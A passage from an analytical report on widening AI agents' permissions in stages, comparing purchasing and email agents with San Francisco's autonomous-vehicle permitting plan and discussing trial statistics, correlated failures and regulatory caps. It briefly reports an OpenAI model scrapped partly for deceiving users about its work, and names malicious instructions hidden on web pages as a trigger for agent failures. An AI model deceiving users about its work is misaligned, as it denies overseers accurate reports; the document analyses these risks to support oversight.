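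The only practice that has become entrenched is letting agents act without a person checking every action. Anthropic can change what its classifier blocks at any time, and has already made some categories, such as sending secrets to outsiders, impossible to approve in auto mode. A regulator could require such limits, or independent tests of the classifier, without preventing users from running agents overnight. Share trading similarly came to rely on automatic limits instead of human approval.

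Unsupervised shopping is still easy to prevent. Wallet is just over three weeks old, works only with American cards, and requires approval for every purchase. Regulators can still restrict advance approval, or decide who pays for an agent's mistakes, before OpenAI offers advance approval and people come to rely on it. Companies can also withdraw an entire agent, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent.

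Access to email, calendars and files is harder to judge. A user can disconnect an account in a few clicks, but an assistant becomes more useful as it learns about its user, so disconnecting it will be a greater loss each month. OpenAI treats memory as a separate setting, so removing access to a mailbox may not erase what the agent has already learned from it. More than 10 million people signed up for Muse within weeks, so Meta may soon have a user base like the one Uber could mobilise, although few of them have used the agent for long.

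Permissions can also outlast the software a user granted them to. Dots launched on a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI executives presented it as much better aligned than a successor the company had just scrapped, partly because the successor regularly deceived users about its work. In November OpenAI began sending some tasks to cheaper models, and it released two newer models the same month. Someone who connected an email account in September may therefore have a different model reading it now.

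OpenAI has switched Dots on by default for its Enterprise customers and is charging them nothing extra until 13 January. Their decisions about paying for it after that will be a further test of dependence, since companies whose staff have handed over routine work by then will find it harder to give Dots up.

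## Widening an agent's permissions in stages

OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, goods or time. That would be one step in a *staged expansion*, in which a deployer widens an agent's permissions in steps and each step depends on evidence from the one before. Each stage has to specify what kinds of action the agent may take, how much value it may put at risk, whether anyone can undo its mistakes, how many people may use it, and how much of its work a person reviews.

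These limits can partly replace one another. An agent that spends up to $20 on returnable goods needs less review than one that books non-refundable flights. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, gives the example of a finance agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment but cannot send it until the required people approve. Requiring approval at that point is sensible because a payment is easy to cancel before it is sent but often not afterwards.

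### Scales of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to work without its user. A very capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. They describe five roles for the user. An *operator* plans the work and asks the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives advice while the agent plans and acts. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An *observer* can only watch the agent and switch it off.

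This scale measures the user's involvement but not the stakes. An approver may be signing off on a grocery order or a change to a chemical plant. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, therefore rates what a system can do (C1 to C5) separately from what it may do (A1 to A5). The system's capability sets the maximum permission level, and reviewers lower that level if necessary until the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

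| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | What the agent may do (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Carry out single tasks when a person calls on it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Recommend, while people take every action |
| 3 | Consultant | Carry out a workflow under supervision, with approval, a way to undo each action or a way to limit the harm |
| 4 | Approver | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps |
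| 5 | Observer | Run an operation under policies that people set beforehand |

The two scales do not line up exactly, so "level 3" means little unless the speaker names the scale.

ExxonMobil has held two systems one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. If conditions change, the company can lower it to A2 without reassessing its capability. The other system advises engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It may only recommend, because nobody can take back a wrongly sized part once it is down a well. These examples show that a firm will sometimes hold back a capable agent. However, Zheng and colleagues are describing their own employer's systems, and the employer decides which risks it accepts.

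Feng and colleagues propose that a third party (a government agency, non-profit or company) issue an *autonomy certificate* stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and setting. The developer would submit the agent with an *autonomy case*, a documented argument that it never exceeds that level, and the certifier would test the agent privately.

One proposed way to measure an agent's level of autonomy is to run it alone first, then add help from a user until it succeeds often enough. This seems to measure how much help the agent needs, not whether it will ask before acting. Even with a perfect certificate, a shop would know that the agent asks before paying but not how often it orders the wrong thing. Deciding whether to widen an agent's permissions therefore also requires evidence about its errors.

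### San Francisco's five stages

The most detailed plan with numerical gates is for autonomous cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA)'s *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) adopted a proposal by the agency's staff. The city had already suggested a staged "Path to Deployment" in early 2020, according to the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA). California's regulators adopted neither plan, and the city has no permitting role of its own.

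| Stage | Cars per 250,000 residents | Where and when | Top speed | Miles needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 100 | Almost anywhere, at any time | 65 mph | None |
| Driverless pilot, no fares | 50 | Mainly quiet residential areas, evenings | 25 mph | 2 million with a safety driver |
| Commercial 1 | 100 | Mainly quiet residential areas, evenings | 25 mph | 1 million driverless |
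| Commercial 2 | 500 | Outside the urban core, midday and evenings | 35 mph | 2 million driverless |
| Commercial 3 | 1,000 | Almost anywhere, at any time | 65 mph | 5 million driverless |

To advance, a company must also keep its rates of crashes, injuries and deaths below the national averages for human drivers, which SFCTA used as placeholders. The limits on lesser failures tighten at each stage. To enter the first commercial stage, a company's cars may make at most one unplanned stop of more than two minutes about every 600 miles, and for the last stage the limit is one every 8,000 miles.

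Companies do not report enough data to test the plan on a real fleet, so SFCTA simulated a fictional company called Omicron. Omicron completed the first commercial stage in three months but stayed in the second for more than two years. For the last 18 months of that time, only its unplanned stops kept it from advancing.

The limit on deaths could not have worked the same way. Cars exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would cause about 0.07 deaths in 5 million miles, so almost any fleet would reach the last stage without a death. SFCTA accepts this, and says its plan mainly provides *risk management*, which limits the public's exposure to danger, rather than *proof of safety*, which demonstrates good results with statistical rigour.

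### How much a clean trial proves

If an agent fails each task independently with probability p, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of an agent that has completed n tasks without a failure. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such runs would succeed.

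After an agent completes 100 tasks with no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 3 per cent. After 500, it is 0.6 per cent. Showing at the same confidence level that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails.

Most published gates are far smaller. If doctors had found nothing wrong in Utah's first 250 AI renewals, the error rate could still have been 1.2 per cent. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), a proposal for agents that release software, sets gates of 30, 50 and 100 actions. An agent gains nearly full autonomy at the last gate if it has completed 100 deployments with a 95 per cent success rate and no policy violations. An agent that breaks policy in 1 per cent of deployments, on average, would have a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 without a violation.

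In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove such cars safe before release, and called for rules designed to change as evidence came in.

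Waymo has since driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). It drove most of those miles while carrying passengers, so it gathered the evidence RAND described after getting the permission that evidence might have supported. The total also spans years of software changes, while the 275-million-mile figure assumes the system stays the same.

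Less serious crashes happen often enough to measure sooner. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The 3/n rule also assumes somebody notices every failure. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, human testers refused only 13.6 per cent of plainly dangerous commands. If people checking an agent's purchases caught errors at that rate, the upper bound on its error rate after 500 apparently clean purchases would be about 4.4 per cent instead of 0.6. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes promoting an agent partly on how rarely people correct its work, and warns that few corrections may mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. A better test for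 promotion would include planted errors, to measure how many the reviewers catch.

Testers must also measure how often an agent completes whole tasks. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calculates that an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a task of 20 independent steps only 36 per cent of the time. A trial that scored only single steps would make this agent look nearly ready to work alone.

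### One purchasing agent, ten million users

If an agent makes one wrong purchase in 10,000, a trial of 500 purchases has a 95 per cent chance of showing no errors, even if the developer checks each one perfectly. If the developer then releases the agent to ten million people who each use it to buy something once a week, it will make about 1,000 wrong purchases a week.

The trial correctly showed that the error rate was probably below 0.6 per cent, but at that scale this could still mean as many as 60,000 wrong purchases a week. The mistake was to justify a large release with a result that might justify a small one.

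A regulator or developer could instead set the number of users according to the evidence on the agent's error rate. Suppose the limit is ten wrong purchases a week and each user makes one purchase a week. If the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6 per cent, the agent can have about 1,700 users, who will make about 30,000 purchases in 18 weeks. If none of those goes wrong, the bound falls to 0.01 per cent and the agent can have 100,000 users.

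An agent with the error rate in this example would more likely make about three mistakes in those 18 weeks. The bound would then be about 2.6 in 10,000, which would allow about 39,000 users. Expansion on these terms starts slowly but takes months rather than decades, because purchasing errors are much more common than fatal crashes.

Ten errors is a crude limit, since one wrong purchase may cost $5 and another $5,000. A cap on the value of each purchase would make the errors easier to compare. It would also limit the harm from kinds of mistakes that didn't occur in the trial.

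### Failures that arrive together

These calculations assume that purchases go wrong independently of one another. Copies of the same agent violate this assumption because they share a model and instructions, and often visit the same websites.

A trial is less informative than its size suggests when its outcomes share causes. If the agent's success depends entirely on how a shop has built its checkout page, 500 purchases from ten shops are only as informative as one purchase from each shop. The upper bound on failures is then about 26 per cent of shops.

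Correlated errors also concentrate the harm in time. Suppose two agents each make ten million purchases a week and average one error in 10,000. One makes about 1,000 scattered errors every week, which shops and card companies could handle as ordinary refunds. The other gets every purchase wrong in one week out of 10,000 and makes no errors in the rest. A trial of the second agent would almost certainly miss the bad week and find no errors, however many purchases it included.

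Knight Capital's runaway server and the Baidu robotaxis that stopped together in Wuhan were failures of this kind. For a purchasing agent, the trigger might be a software update, a large shop's redesign or a malicious instruction hidden on a popular page. *From Determinism to Delegation* notes that agents' errors are often correlated and can cascade.

Developers can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to a few users first. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends this for agents that modify themselves. The new version runs with limited traffic or permissions and an explicit stop condition, and someone has the authority to stop it. If it fails, the old version replaces it. However, restoring the old version does not reverse what the new one did in the outside world. A limited release also does not protect against a failure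 triggered months later. That requires automatic limits across the whole fleet, such as a pause when total spending or cancelled orders suddenly rise.

### How stages can create a fait accompli

Granting permissions in stages is supposed to keep refusal possible, but it can also make refusal harder, because each grant makes the next look like a small extension of something already approved. The FAA justified later Section 333 exemptions by their similarity to earlier ones, and Utah reused Doctronic's review numbers for the next company without evidence that they were right.

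Users meanwhile come to rely on what each stage allows. According to SFCTA, driverless cars made 3,576 trips in San Francisco in March 2022 and 400,731 in December 2024. A regulator that found a serious problem in March 2022 would have inconvenienced very few people by stopping the service. An agent's users may also give up the alternative. A household that has let an agent buy its groceries for a year may no longer have anyone who keeps track of what it needs.

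The design of the scale can add to this pressure. San Francisco's stages end in almost unrestricted service, so anyone who accepts the plan has also accepted that outcome, and later arguments are about timing. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by allowing that a system may stay at a low permitted level permanently. They expect most real systems to stay between A1 and A3.

Granting exceptions does not inevitably loosen the general rule. The FAA has kept most commercial drones within their operators' sight for ten years while granting individual waivers. It could do so because each waiver applied to only one company and the rule stayed in force for everyone else. By contrast, an AI company that loosens a default setting changes it for millions of users at once.

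### Which remedies have worked

Zoox's record suggests that an expiry date, which is meant to end a permission unless regulators act, can instead lead them to expand it. By the time Zoox's demonstration exemption was about to lapse, the company had a running service, and the easiest decision for NHTSA was to expand the exemption. Europe's procedure for Tesla's driving system sets stricter terms for ending a provisional approval, but cars already built under that approval can still go on the road after it ends.

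An expiry date therefore needs a plan for existing users, such as a return to approving each purchase. Dates are also a poor fit for software that changes every few weeks. Feng and colleagues propose that a certificate lapse instead when the agent's model, tools or setting changes, with a quicker review for minor updates. Under that rule, OpenAI's Dots would have needed a new review within two months of launch, when the company began sending some tasks to different models. An expiry date is still a useful backstop in case outside conditions change while the agent stays the same.

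Caps on numbers have better support. They limit total harm even when nobody knows the failure rate, and they reduce the number of people who would object to a withdrawal. New York's first attempt to cap Uber failed, and the city needed three more years to impose a cap. In California, the state's commissioners declined to limit Cruise's fleet, and soon afterward the DMV had to ask the company to halve it.

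For agents, the cap should cover total activity as well as the number of users, since one user may run many agents. OpenAI's $100 price effectively capped Dots at first, but the company removed that cap without any outside test. Meta's agent, Muse, had no such cap.

Step-back triggers narrow or withdraw permissions after an agreed event. They have worked when a machine could detect the event and act on it, as with the five-second pause that ended the flash crash. Cruise's suspension, by contrast, came three weeks late because officials first had to learn what had happened.

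Rare events are poor triggers for automatic demotion. In SFCTA's simulation, Omicron had one minor collision in its first 309,000 driverless miles, which put its rate at more than twice the limit. A fleet exactly at the limit would have at least one collision in that distance about a third of the time. SFCTA therefore placed Omicron on provisional status, which required it to show a falling rate each quarter, rather than sending it back a stage. *The Digital Apprentice* describes automatic demotion for an agent when people have to correct too much of its work. That suits frequent, minor errors, but for a rare, serious one, a short automatic pause followed by a human decision is more sensible.

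Triggers and gates both depend on data, and so far deployers have held most of it. California's commissioners had to vote in 2023 with much of the companies' evidence redacted. The state now requires fuller reports, but SFCTA complained in 2025 that the first ones were still heavily redacted and that some confidentiality claims had been "under review" for more than three years. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, agree that public crash reports lack the mileage figures needed for a credible assessment.

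Purchasing agents are easier to monitor from outside than agents that read email. Card networks and banks already record payments, refunds and disputes, so they could count an agent's disputed purchases without relying on its maker. They would not know whether the agent had bought what its user asked for, and some users will never notice when it hasn't. For agents that read email, an independent record of mistakes would expose private messages to another organisation.

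The remaining remedy is to make the deployer justify the new permission at each stage instead of simply pointing to the old one. San Francisco asked for something like this before the 2023 vote, objecting that a blanket approval would leave every later expansion at Waymo's "sole discretion", but the commissioners gave the approval anyway. The eye-screening systems are the best example in favour of this approach, since each later maker had to provide its own clinical data.

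Widening permissions in stages causes delay and repetition, as drone companies found when they had to apply separately for flights beyond the operator's sight. NHTSA's Operational Authorizations are a compromise. They require a review of each new city or capability but give the public little say.

Requiring a new justification for wider permissions is most useful when the agent would be taking a different kind of action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for running scientific computations in which an agent may read files and edit the user's own directories without approval but must ask before submitting any job. Its developers would consider letting the agent resubmit a job after a repair only if there were evidence that it could do so reliably without human correction. A record of safe file edits would not provide that evidence. By the same reasoning, a year of accurate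 grocery orders should not qualify an agent to buy insurance.

### Delay has victims too

Slow expansion also does harm if the machine is better than what it replaces. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of 500 possible futures. In one, driverless cars 10 per cent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020 and improve with use, saving 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future modelled. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a driverless car company, and said this had no influence on the report.

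The argument against demanding perfection is strong, and Waymo's crash record has made it stronger, but it is a weaker argument against stages. The model compares sale in 2020 with sale in 2040, whereas a stage gate may delay wider release by only months. It also assumes that the cars are 10 per cent safer at the start. By Kalra and Paddock's own formula, measuring a death rate even to within 10 per cent would take about 35 billion miles. A regulator in 2020 could not have known whether a car was slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than human drivers, and limiting the number of cars is a reasonable response to that uncertainty. Kalra added that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would.

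The argument is weaker for purchasing agents, because an ordinary shopper who waits a few months loses only convenience. It applies more to medicine. A patient without a regular doctor may go without a needed drug while state officials in Utah collect evidence, so any fair test of Utah's stages should count missed treatment as well as bad prescriptions.

### Large firms and paper stages

Stages with fixed requirements favour companies that can meet them quickly. In SFCTA's simulation, a car in full service covers about 1,300 miles a month. At that rate, a start-up with ten cars would need almost 13 years to reach the 2 million miles required for the driverless pilot, and could not charge fares during that time. Meta could collect 30,000 agent purchases in an afternoon, while a small rival might need a year.

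Tying permission to evidence, as in the purchasing example, removes some of this disadvantage. A small company with 1,700 users would need only 500 clean purchases to serve them, and more only as it grew. Small firms can sometimes pass demanding tests, as IDx did with its eye-screening trial. But under any gate, a firm with few users will learn about rare failures more slowly. Regulators could help by publishing what they learn from the largest operators' failures, so that newcomers don't have to rediscover them.

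The more serious objection is that a company may publish stages and then advance whenever it wants to. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) describe four stages, from assisted agents to "governed autonomy". They say that demonstrated reliability should drive progress, but their description of the stages gives no figure for how much reliability is enough. Doctronic's agreement with Utah also set no pass mark.

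Numbers are not enough either if the company that wants to advance also collects them and chooses the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic can widen their agents' permissions by changing a default, and no outsider can hold them at the previous stage. California's regulators had the power to hold a company back, but according to SFCTA, neither the DMV nor the CPUC had set a minimum safety standard for any of their permits. Draft state rules would let the DMV restrict, suspend or revoke a permit on its own judgment, and SFCTA (2025) asked for meaningful revisions to them, starting with performance standards. San Francisco has written such standards for all five of its stages but has no authority to apply them.
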